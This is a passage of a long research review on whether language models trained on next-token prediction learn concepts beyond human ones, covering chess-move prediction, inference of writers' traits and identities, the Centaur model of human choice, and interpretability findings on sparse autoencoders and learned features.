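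Metaculus's simple bots all used the same prompt and news service, so their scores give some idea of what longer reasoning adds. GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 with long reasoning and 6.5 without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.9 with it and 6.2 without, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. More elaborate systems seem to do better still. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to everyone, the simple Claude bot came 33rd out of 1,130, according to Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026*. A bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) by Robert de Neufville, who works with the company.

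### What base models could already do

De Neufville doubted that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge until they began solving important open problems in mathematics. But the strongest systems of 2026, including those that proved major theorems, also used reinforcement learning, long written reasoning or tools, so their achievements don't show what next-token prediction alone rewards.

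Comparing a model before and after this later training can show part of what the training added. On BrainBench, base models did better than versions of the same models trained for conversation, so their success there did not come from later training. In mathematics, reinforcement learning usually improves scores, and the question is whether it creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

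*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The researchers let the base model try each problem 64 times. It solved every problem at least once, and about 24% of its attempts succeeded. So the base model could already solve these problems, but not reliably. Longer training did modestly improve reasoning.

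*MATH-Beyond* (2025) used a harder test, made up only of problems that the base model fails to solve in 1,024 attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning made only modest gains, while models that learned from a stronger model's written reasoning did better. The paper concludes that the base models may be able to learn such solutions, but reinforcement learning often fails to discover them.

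If every attempt at a problem fails, reinforcement learning has no success to reward, much as a program that can't break the cipher in Christiano's rock-paper-scissors game has no gradient to follow. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses this problem by having a teacher help with a small number of problems just beyond the model's ability. Once some attempts succeed, ordinary reinforcement learning can build on them. Models trained this way solved more problems within 256 attempts, and solved them more consistently, than models trained without the teacher.

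In these experiments, most of the ability that reinforcement learning brought out was already in the base model, though the right training could extend it. But the models were small and the problems had known solutions in ordinary mathematics, so the results don't show whether the ideas in a new proof from 2026 came from predicting text or from the training that followed. Researchers would need to test the base versions of the systems that produced such proofs, for instance by checking whether they already gave unusually high probability to the key steps of a proof that no human had written.

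## What text models infer about writers and their mistakes

Models may predict text better than people partly because they infer more about the writer. Someone who complains online about waiting to make a "hook turn" probably lives in Melbourne, where this unusual maneuver is common. A model that infers this can give higher probability to the names of Melbourne's suburbs and football teams in that person's later posts.

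### Age, sex and place from ordinary text

The hook turn example comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023). They asked nine language models to guess eight traits, including age, income and place of birth, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched 85.5% of 1,066 labels, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2%. It was right about sex 98% of the time, location 86%, age 78% and income 63%. After a commercial tool removed places, names, dates and similar details from the comments, GPT-4 still got 55% of locations right, because slang and other indirect clues remained.

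These scores can't show that GPT-4 beat people, because the labels were the researchers' own guesses from reading the comments. If GPT-4 noticed something true that they had missed, it got no credit. The comparison also favored the human readers, who could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine for the hardest cases. GPT-4 had only the text, yet it correctly inferred many of the 51 labels for which people had needed the forum's name. It therefore came close to matching careful human readers, in about 1/240 of the time.

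Dating profiles provide better labels, because users state their own sex and age. In a 2024 test, researchers gave GPT-3.5 about 300 words from each of roughly 300 profiles:

| Trait | GPT-3.5 | Always guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 86% | 50% |
| Ethnicity | 82% | 60% |
| College education | 79% | 56% |
| Over 30 or not | 66% | 53% |
| Sexual orientation | 67% | 93% |

GPT-3.5 did much better than the simple rule on some traits and much worse on sexual orientation. No human readers took the test, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

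A group supervised by Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg looked for such traits inside a model. They had a language model play users of known age, sex, education and social class, then fitted probes to the activity of a model that read the conversations. The best probes identified each trait at least 94% of the time. Invented users may be caricatures, so the group also tried the probes on 19 real people as they chatted. Average accuracy rose from about 55% early in the conversation to about 80% later. We would expect this from a model that updates its estimate of the user with each message, but the participants could see the probes' readings and may have changed how they wrote.

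All of these are variables people already have concepts for. At most, the models go past human concepts in the mildest sense, by estimating a familiar variable better than people can, but so far the evidence shows them doing about as well as a careful reader. The probes couldn't have found an unfamiliar variable, because the researchers fitted each probe to a trait they had already named.

### Recognizing a particular writer

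A writer's identity is finer than any of these traits, since it determines all of them. Some models can recognize it from very little text. The researcher janus found that the base version of GPT-4 could name Gwern Branwen as the author of a 300-word comment, with 92% confidence. Because this was a base model, the ability came from next-token prediction. Gwern has published a great deal, though, so the training data probably contained many examples of the same style.

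Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested less famous writers in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly said who they were, and removed the details that directly identified them. An AI agent with web access correctly named 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. People who disclose their identity are probably easier to recognize than people who try to hide it. In a harder test, the agent identified nine of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, as far as the researchers could verify.

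Lermen and colleagues also compared a system built on language models with an older statistical method at matching accounts on two websites. When both were set so that 99% of their matches were correct, the new system found 45.1% of the true matches and the old one found 0.1%. They think the models used clues that a skilled investigator would also recognize, such as a person's job and interests, rather than superhuman insight. In their view, the main change was that the work took much less effort. They estimate that a person might need hours for what the agent did in minutes.

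Writing style is a more likely source of clues that people overlook. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) combines numerical measures of style with a language model's reasoning and reports high accuracy at attributing news articles to their authors. A writer may have habits of punctuation or word order that neither they nor their readers have noticed. Although authorship is a familiar concept, the pattern that identifies a particular writer may have no name. None of these studies isolates such a pattern and shows that existing terms can't describe it.

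### Predicting chess players' mistakes

Researchers have a hard time testing whether a model can predict a writer's mistakes in ordinary text, because they often can't tell how skilled the writer is or how bad the mistake was. In chess they can measure both, because online players have ratings based on their results and chess programs can estimate how much each move lowers a player's chance of winning.

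*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict human chess moves. Each network trained on 12 million games between players in a different rating band, with the bands ranging from 1100 to 1900. On about 500,000 positions from each band, the networks predicted between 46% and 53% of the players' moves. Each did best on players rated close to those it had learned from.

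Versions of Stockfish, a strong chess program that searches ahead for the best move, did worse, matching 33% to 41% of human moves. Limiting how far Stockfish looks ahead weakens its play but didn't help it predict weak players' moves. The versions that looked furthest ahead predicted moves best at almost every level. A weak player's mistakes therefore differ from those of a strong program with a limited search, and a model has to learn them from human games.

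Some of these mistakes are common to many players. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether a player would blunder, meaning make a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. It was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For positions that had come up more than ten times, they also tried to predict whether over a tenth of the players who faced each one had blundered, and their best network was right 76.9% of the time. They suggest this task was easier because grouping players reduces noise. This fits Kulveit's distinction between random errors, which nobody should try to predict, and systematic ones.

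Later versions replaced the nine networks with one that takes the players' ratings as input. *Maia-2* (2024) reports better predictions than the original Maia, with the largest gains on blunders and other errors. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which predicted 57.1% of moves on a set of 884,049 positions. On the same positions, Maia-2 predicted 52.0% and the original Maia 51.6%. GPT-3.5, a general language model, predicted 53.7%, but its input included the earlier moves of each game, while the two older Maias received only the current position.

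Earlier moves help predict a player's next move, even though the current position almost entirely determines which moves are legal and which are good. Monroe and colleagues found that showing a model with Maia-3's design the previous seven positions improved its predictions substantially, while showing it 31 added almost nothing more. They point out that earlier moves can reveal a player's plans and weaknesses. Both are latent variables in the player's mind, and chess players talk about them. The tests compare Maia only with other programs, so they don't show whether an experienced coach would predict the moves better.

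### Estimating skill without being told

The Maia networks learned about skill from ratings that researchers supplied. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) tested whether a model would learn to estimate skill without being given ratings. He trained small language models to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million games, without giving them the rules or a picture of the board.

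Karvonen then trained a probe to tell whether the player with the white pieces was rated below 1550 or above 2050. On the larger model, the probe was right 90.5% of the time. A probe on an untrained network of the same size was right 69.3% of the time, because even random weights pass on some information about the moves. Training accounts for the difference. Skill helps predict moves because a weaker player will often blunder in a position that a stronger player handles easily.

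Karvonen tested whether the model used its estimate. He took the model's average activity in games between stronger players, subtracted its average activity in games between weaker ones, and added the difference to the model's activity while it played against the weakest level of Stockfish. From the normal starting position, adding the difference raised the model's score only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it reduced the score to 11.9%.

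The effect was much larger when each game began with 20 random moves. The unaltered model scored only 16.7% in these games, and adding the skill direction raised this to 43.2%. Random moves look like a very weak player's, and the probe classified 99.4% of these games as low skill. The most likely explanation is that the model could play better but predicted bad moves because they were the more accurate continuation of such a game.

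This is some of the clearest evidence that next-token prediction can lead a model to infer a writer's trait and rely on it. However, chess players already measure this trait, and Karvonen didn't compare the model's estimates with those of human experts.

### Emulating a blunder or knowing better

When a model predicts that a weak chess player will overlook a threat, the model may have detected the threat or missed it too. Yudkowsky compared the model to an actress who knows more than the character whose mistakes she acts out. Kulveit replied that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that causes it. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, tested this on the chess model Maia-2.

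Researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicted a blunder when given a low player rating and the best move when given a high one. They changed only the rating and used probes to look for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in the network's activity. The probes were right about 96% of the time on average, and this accuracy barely changed with the rating. The network still represented a threat when it predicted that the player would ignore it.

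The probes alone can't show whether this information is enough to find a better move, so Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which turns the network's internal activity into a choice of move. They trained a separate version for each of 71 concepts. At the lowest ratings, the share of test positions in which the network chose the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained the final layer only on activity produced with the highest rating, the share at the lowest ratings still reached 80.0%. Most of the information needed to find the better move was therefore present in the network when it predicted the blunder.

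Strengthening the internal features most closely associated with each concept, without retraining the network, raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings to 42.7%. Strengthening random features raised it to only 16.3%.

On these positions, Maia-2 is more like the actress than like a player who doesn't see the threat. This may be partly because the network analyzes the board before the rating has any effect, and the same weights serve players of every level. Representing threats that weak players always miss would be less useful to a network trained only on their games. The concepts concern only the current position, so the experiment doesn't show whether Maia-2 still calculates a long sequence of moves when it predicts a player who can't.

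That last question may have a different answer. The newer Maia-3 represents a rating as a point on a line between two learned vectors, one for very weak play and one for very strong. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that moving along this line towards stronger play brings deeper layers of the network into use. If predicting a weak player takes less processing, the network might track the board as well as ever but do less of the computation that builds on it, and so emulate part of the mistake.

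Maia-2 holds the information needed to find the better move, but the results don't show that it represents a blunder it predicts as a mistake. The retrained layers also don't suggest that the weak play hides a single expert-level ability, because a layer trained on one concept usually did worse than the original on positions that involved other concepts. The researchers chose concepts with exact definitions, so all 172 are ones that people already have.

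### Playing better than the players

A chess model trained on weak players' games can beat those players without learning anything they don't know. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on written records of games by players below a maximum rating. The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500, but the model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

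How often a model trained on players' moves finds the best move depends on how it picks from its predictions. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the rest split evenly among six bad ones, 10% each. A well-trained model learns these frequencies. If it picks moves at random according to these probabilities, it finds the best move 40% of the time, as the players do, but if it always picks the most likely move, it finds the best one every time. A setting called the temperature controls this, and at temperatures near zero the model nearly always picks the most likely move.

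Zhang and colleagues prove that the low temperature is necessary in their basic set-up. Suppose there are k players, all equally likely to face each position. If f₁ to fₖ are their move probabilities, a perfect predictor learns the average

f = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ)/k.

When the predictor samples from f, the expected quality of its moves is then the average of the players' expected qualities, which can't exceed that of the best player. Choosing the most probable move instead works like a majority vote. It removes errors that differ from player to player, because no single error gets enough votes to win.

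The vote can't remove errors that players share. If 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% all make the same mistake, the most likely move is the mistake. A model that always picks the most likely move does worse in that position than the players did on average. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg successfully predicted where many people blunder, which suggests that such positions are common.

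Zhang and colleagues explain the third model's failure in a similar way. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player isn't like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, moves were less varied in the games of players rated up to 1500, which supports this explanation. The researchers couldn't measure variety in most positions after the opening because those positions occur only once.

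The improvement also goes beyond what the loss rewards, because the loss is lowest when a model predicts the players' mistakes at their real frequencies. Training therefore teaches the model to expect those mistakes, and a person turns its predictions into better play by setting the temperature. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can produce solutions human experts couldn't devise.

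A model can outdo its sources in other ways even when they share errors. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained GPT-2 on statements by simulated experts about fictional people and places. When the experts' errors were independent, the vote among 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts let the model answer more than 80% of questions correctly. But Abreu and colleagues point out that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it. A model can still do better than any one source if people write mostly about what they know. Lawyers write more about law than other people do, so correct statements about law can outnumber a popular mistake.

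Abreu and colleagues also describe a case where no expert knows the answer. One expert might know which town a singer comes from, and another which country the town is in. A model that stores both facts in a common form can work out the singer's country. This knowledge is new, as it was in the experiments where models identified an unnamed city from separate documents. But "town" and "country" are the experts' own concepts. To show that a model had gone beyond those concepts, an experiment would need a question whose answer depended on a distinction none of the experts made.

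### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Marcel Binz and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained further on written accounts of 160 psychology experiments, which contain more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Centaur predicts each choice as the next token. It predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than psychologists' existing models did. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task, the task's structure or the subject area.

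A psychologist's model usually covers one kind of task and has a few parameters. If Centaur predicts behavior better than these models, it has probably learned patterns that they leave out. Those patterns would be good candidates for unnamed variables.

Binz and colleagues followed up one of them in a task where people chose between options rated by several experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, had generated the explanation that people switch between two simple strategies according to a strict rule. The researchers looked at choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this rule did not. In these cases, people had picked the option with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers then replaced the strict switch with a weighted average of the two strategies, which gave a model that predicted as well as Centaur and was easy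 to understand. Centaur had captured a regularity that the earlier explanation missed, but people could describe it in familiar terms once they had examined those choices.

Much of the criticism of Centaur concerns whether it explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behavior without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism, and that the same method would work on almost any data with statistical regularities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that two systems can produce the same answers by entirely different processes, so a match between Centaur's choices and people's doesn't show that it thinks as they do. These objections count against Centaur as a theory of the mind, but they matter less for whether prediction leads to variables finer than ours, since a process unlike ours might be more likely to use them.

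When a model predicts someone's next choice, it can usually see their earlier ones. People often repeat themselves, so a model may score well by continuing a pattern without capturing what produced it. Generating a whole series of human-looking choices from scratch is harder. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) therefore test Centaur on both tasks, and they don't consider it ready to replace human participants.

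A more recent paper, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), is somewhat more favorable. AI agents used experiments on Centaur, each with 25 simulated participants, to develop theories of how people choose. The paper reports, from tests on ten human experiments, that such theories can carry over to people. Centaur's simulated choices must therefore preserve some of the structure of real ones. The agents had to state that structure as a theory, so these results concern the part that can be put into words.

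### Traits that nobody has named

The closest example of a trait without a name comes from chess. Two players with the same rating can play very differently, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg suggested in 2020 that better predictors might reveal new distinctions between players. Several groups have since built models of individual players. According to *Matilda* (2026), adjusting Maia to one person improved its predictions of that person's moves by 4 to 5 percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 of their games. Maia4All, a later system from *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), replaces Maia-2's description of a rating level with a learned list of numbers for each player. According to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), Maia4All needs as few as 20 games.

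These lists capture something that a rating leaves out, so a rating and a list together describe a player more finely than a rating alone. *Matilda* starts from predictions based on rating and learns a list that describes only what those predictions miss, which it treats as the player's style. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes an earlier system by other researchers, in which each player's list determines how to combine a set of small adjustments to a network. The system's designers did not assign meanings to these adjustments in advance, and training shaped them only to improve predictions of the players' moves.

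An unlabelled number may still measure something familiar. Chess players describe each other as aggressive, cautious or fond of certain openings, and the learned numbers may be a more precise version of these descriptions. Researchers could have strong players rate each person's style in ordinary chess terms, then check whether the learned numbers still improve predictions of that person's moves once a model has those ratings. If they did, researchers could find the positions where the numbers improved the predictions and ask experts to explain what the players had in common. A pattern that predicted new games but that the experts couldn't explain would be good evidence of a trait without a human name.

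Even that would not show that next-token prediction finds such traits unaided. These systems are given information about which games belong to which player, and their designers built in a place to store what makes each player different. Karvonen's models had neither, and he already had ratings for the trait he found in them.

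## Whether the concepts found inside models are finer than human ones

Predictions alone rarely reveal which variables a model uses. Interpretability researchers can look for those variables directly by studying the neural network's internal activity.

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, describes Olah's hypothesis about how a network's concepts change as it becomes more capable. Hubinger warned that the post gave his own interpretation of Olah's views. In this hypothesis, very simple models, such as a straight line fitted to data, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger models are confusing because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. With more capacity, the concepts become clearer until the model reaches roughly human ability. Beyond that point, Olah expected the concepts to be "still crisp but now quite alien".

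The post's evidence covers only the stage where concepts become clearer. Olah had found the image-recognition network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. Both networks were trained to sort photographs into categories that people had chosen, so training encouraged them to learn human concepts. It is also unclear where the decline in clarity should begin for language models, since even very small ones predict the next token better than people do. Hubinger suspected that this decline was an artifact of relying on a human interpreter, and that someone with AI help might continue to understand the concepts.

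Something like the decline in Olah's curve also appears between the layers of a single chess network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the center, with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. However, Olah's curve compares weaker networks with stronger ones, not layers within one network. The deeper layers may simply have used the human concepts to choose a move and then stopped storing them in a readable form.

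### Birds and typical birds

Most people would say that robins and penguins are both birds, but that robins are more typical. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models capture both the category and how typical each item is of it. It uses 1,049 items in 34 categories from 1970s psychology experiments in which people rated how well each item fitted its category.

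A model represents each item as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort these embeddings into as many groups as there were human categories. They scored how well the groups matched the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Across more than 40 models, the embeddings at the input layer scored about 0.45 on average, and those from each model's best layer about 0.55. BERT-large scored 0.60 with only 340 million weights, while other models had up to 72 billion.

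Agreement on typicality was much weaker. Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's embedding was to that of its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared these similarities with people's typicality ratings. For most models, the correlation was below 0.2. The layers that separated the categories best did worse on typicality than the input layers.

This doesn't establish that the models' concepts are coarser than ours. The similarity between two embeddings combines everything the model records about the two words, including how common they are. A model could store typicality in a form that a probe could read but that barely affects this similarity. The test also counts every difference from people as a failure, so a model would lose points for sorting birds by a distinction nobody has thought of.

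Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. They score a set of categories by adding two quantities, where a lower total is better: how many bits of information a category label gives about which item it is, and the average squared distance between the items' embeddings and the center of their category. The groups that k-means finds in the models' embeddings always score better than the human categories. But k-means forms groups whose members lie close together in those same embeddings, so human categories would almost certainly score worse, however rich the model's concepts were.

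They also examined 57 snapshots of OLMo-7B, taken as it trained on up to 2.5 trillion tokens. Agreement with human categories reached about 80% of its final level in roughly the first tenth of training, then rose slowly. The model learned broad human categories early and didn't move away from them with further training.

### Larger models

If Olah's curve applies to language models, they should become more like people as they grow, and then less. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested 77 open models with 100 million to 42 billion weights. They asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third, such as whether a banjo or a car is more like a lion. They used the answers to make a map for each model, with similar objects close together, and compared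 it with a map based on 4.7 million human judgments.

Larger models matched people better, with a correlation of 0.45 between size and agreement. Once the researchers accounted for other differences between the models, such as layer width, size no longer made a significant difference. But wider layers also make a model larger, so this doesn't rule out an effect of scale.

Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of agreement with people, and base models agreed less. This could mean that base models' concepts are more foreign to us, or just that base models are worse at answering a question in the requested form. Greater ability did not guarantee a closer match, since several much weaker open models agreed with people more than GPT-5.4 did. FastText, a far simpler system that gives each word a fixed embedding, also matched people notably well.

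Other recent results point in different directions:

- *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) reports that larger models generally agreed slightly less with people about which sentences were similar. The embeddings came from the final layer, and the paper suggests that larger models may store more of a sentence's meaning in their middle layers.
- Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, had five chat models and 20 people rate 766 words on ten qualities. The larger models came closer to the human ratings. The ratings also helped to explain how the brain activity of people listening to a story followed the speaker's, and here models and people differed most on emotion, social meaning and whether something is alive.
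- *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) found that, among models that also process images, larger ones were closer to human similarity judgments before any special tuning.

These studies give slight evidence that larger models are more human-like, but none of them follows a series of otherwise identical base models past the point where Olah expected the change. The reading-time studies found that the models that best predict the next word match human readers less well, though this may be due to memory. A high score for similarity to humans wouldn't rule out finer concepts, because a model could make every distinction humans make and also others that the questions don't test.

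In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) measured how similarly 16 models arrange sentences. Across all pairs of sentences, the distances in one model had an average correlation of about 0.53 with those in another. For very close neighbors alone, the correlation was about 0.10. The models therefore agreed fairly well on which sentences were broadly alike, but hardly at all on how the closest sentences were arranged.

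If text strongly rewarded one particular set of fine distinctions, good predictors should agree on it. But the 16 models included old, small ones, and noise matters more when the distances are nearly equal. Two models could also make the same distinctions but weight them differently. Wu and Khosla cite a study by Gröger and colleagues (2026), which compared vision models with language models and found that more capable ones agreed more about which items are neighbors. So models may be converging somewhat at the fine level too. Any distinctions they share could be ones that people already make or ones that they don't.

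### Feature splitting

Researchers can also search for features without deciding beforehand what the features should mean. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of features, called a dictionary, and reconstructs the model's activity at each token by adding together a few of them. Training penalizes reconstruction errors and the use of too many features at once. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary.

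One feature often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary it split into three features, for letters, digits and encoded text. Another large dictionary had features for individual chemical elements that were missing from a smaller one. This could suggest that the model contains ever finer concepts, and that a big enough dictionary would reveal some that people don't have.

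However, these comparisons use different dictionaries for the same model. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine features can have one for every combination, so it needs to activate only "blue square". The penalty favors the second dictionary, even though the model has no separate concept of a blue square. When Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first, it split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

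Splitting can even produce features that don't seem to match any human concept. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) examined a model that tracks which of two names comes first in a sentence. This variable has only two values, but the autoencoders often split it into ten or more features, each active on a small set of sentences with no obvious meaning in common. Similar features appeared with different random seeds and training data, so they weren't accidents of one run. Someone who didn't know the true variable might have mistaken these features for concepts that people don't have.

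*C²R* (2026) attributes splitting to the autoencoder's training objective, which scores each example separately and doesn't reward using the same feature for similar examples. Changing the objective to encourage consistency reduced splitting without worsening reconstruction.

Leask and colleagues added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Some repeated what was already there, while others contained new information and improved the reconstruction. An autoencoder can't separate two inputs that produce identical activity in the model, so every split reflects some difference in that activity, though the difference might come only from a nearby word. To find out whether a split matters for prediction, researchers could erase the difference between the two features and see whether the loss rises.

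*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) argues that the features in well-known demonstrations may not be typical of the rest. Researchers like to show features they can name, so these demonstrations are poor evidence that a model has only familiar concepts. The paper adds that even a feature people can describe may not play the same role in the model as the concept does in human thought.

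### Counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, gives an example of a variable that helps to predict text but that readers don't use. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum width, such as old emails and court rulings. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but the model receives only a sequence of tokens. It has to estimate how many characters the line already contains, infer the maximum from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit. If 42 of 50 characters are taken, a space followed by "aluminum." needs ten characters and only eight remain, so the line should break.

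The researchers found ten features that together track the number of characters so far in a line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The features mark points along a single curve, and the position on the curve gives the character count. Viewed separately, they might seem to be ten strange concepts, because nobody thinks about lines in these overlapping ranges.

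This is one of the six-dimensional spirals mentioned earlier, which the model compares by rotating them. The curve makes room for about 150 different counts, which on a straight line would either lie too close together to distinguish or require an enormous range of activity.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this count. They replaced the activity for the true count with the average activity for a different count, and the model changed its prediction about where to break the line. Deleting the six dimensions had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break.

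Claude 3.5 Haiku has gone through post-training, but prediction alone can produce such a curve. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a small transformer trained only to predict line breaks. A similar curve appeared suddenly during training, just as the model's predictions became accurate.

Often the writers didn't use the character count either, because their software or a typesetter decided where the lines ended. Unlike the gardener's seed counts, these line breaks never had to pass through the writer's mind, so they are an exception to the anchoring view's chain from world to mind to text. The model learned the variable behind them anyway. But character count is an ordinary human concept that typists once had to track, however oddly the model represents it.

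How the researchers found the curve shows how hard it would be to identify an unfamiliar variable. They started with probes and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities different from those the model represented clearly. The ten features gave them the clue they needed, and they could join these into one curve because anyone can calculate a character count from the text. If nobody had known how to calculate the variable, they might have been left with ten separate, unexplained features.

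### Concepts without a description

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) calls a distinction a xeno-representation if a model uses it and no human concept adequately describes it. The paper argues that researchers could study a xeno-representation before understanding what it means, by locating it in the model, recording when it is active, changing it and measuring the effect on the output.

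Part of their case is mathematical. There are only as many finite descriptions as there are whole numbers, but an idealized network whose activity can vary continuously has a larger infinity of possible properties, so most of those properties have no description. The same is true of an ideal thermometer, since there are more possible sets of temperatures than descriptions, but this doesn't give the thermometer alien concepts. A real network stores its numbers with limited precision, so it has finitely many states, and a long enough list of states could describe any of their properties.

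Pierucci and colleagues accept that it is an empirical question whether trained models use such distinctions. They point out that most current methods start from human labels, so they are best at finding concepts that models share with us. One method they discuss instead translates a model's activity into ordinary language, then tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. The reconstruction error measures how much information the description left out. The missing information might include foreign concepts, but it could also be familiar details, such as the exact character count.

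### What AlphaZero taught grandmasters

The best evidence that a network can have useful concepts people lack comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned entirely by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's internal activity for directions that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept only the concepts that seemed missing from human games and that another network could learn from examples.

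They then gave four grandmasters chess puzzles based on these concepts. The grandmasters first tried to solve some themselves, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the study was small and had no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from practice or from learning what sort of move AlphaZero tends to play. Still, these were among the best players in the world, with centuries of chess theory to draw on, and they often missed the right move until they saw the examples. This suggests that AlphaZero had learned useful concepts that experts had overlooked. Because Schut and colleagues kept only the concepts that could be taught, their results don't show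 whether AlphaZero also has concepts that people could never learn.

AlphaZero, however, like AlphaGo Zero, was rewarded for winning, not for predicting what people would do. The study shows that a network can learn concepts beyond human ones and that people can sometimes learn them too. It does not show that predicting text rewards such concepts.

Researchers could try a similar experiment with a base model trained on scientific papers. They could look for internal directions that help it predict the results of new experiments, and set aside any that existing scientific terms can account for. They could then show one group of scientists examples that differ along one of the remaining directions, show another group the same number of randomly chosen examples, and test both groups on experiments they hadn't seen. If the first group improved more, the model would probably have learned something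 from human writing that scientists could use but had not yet put into words.
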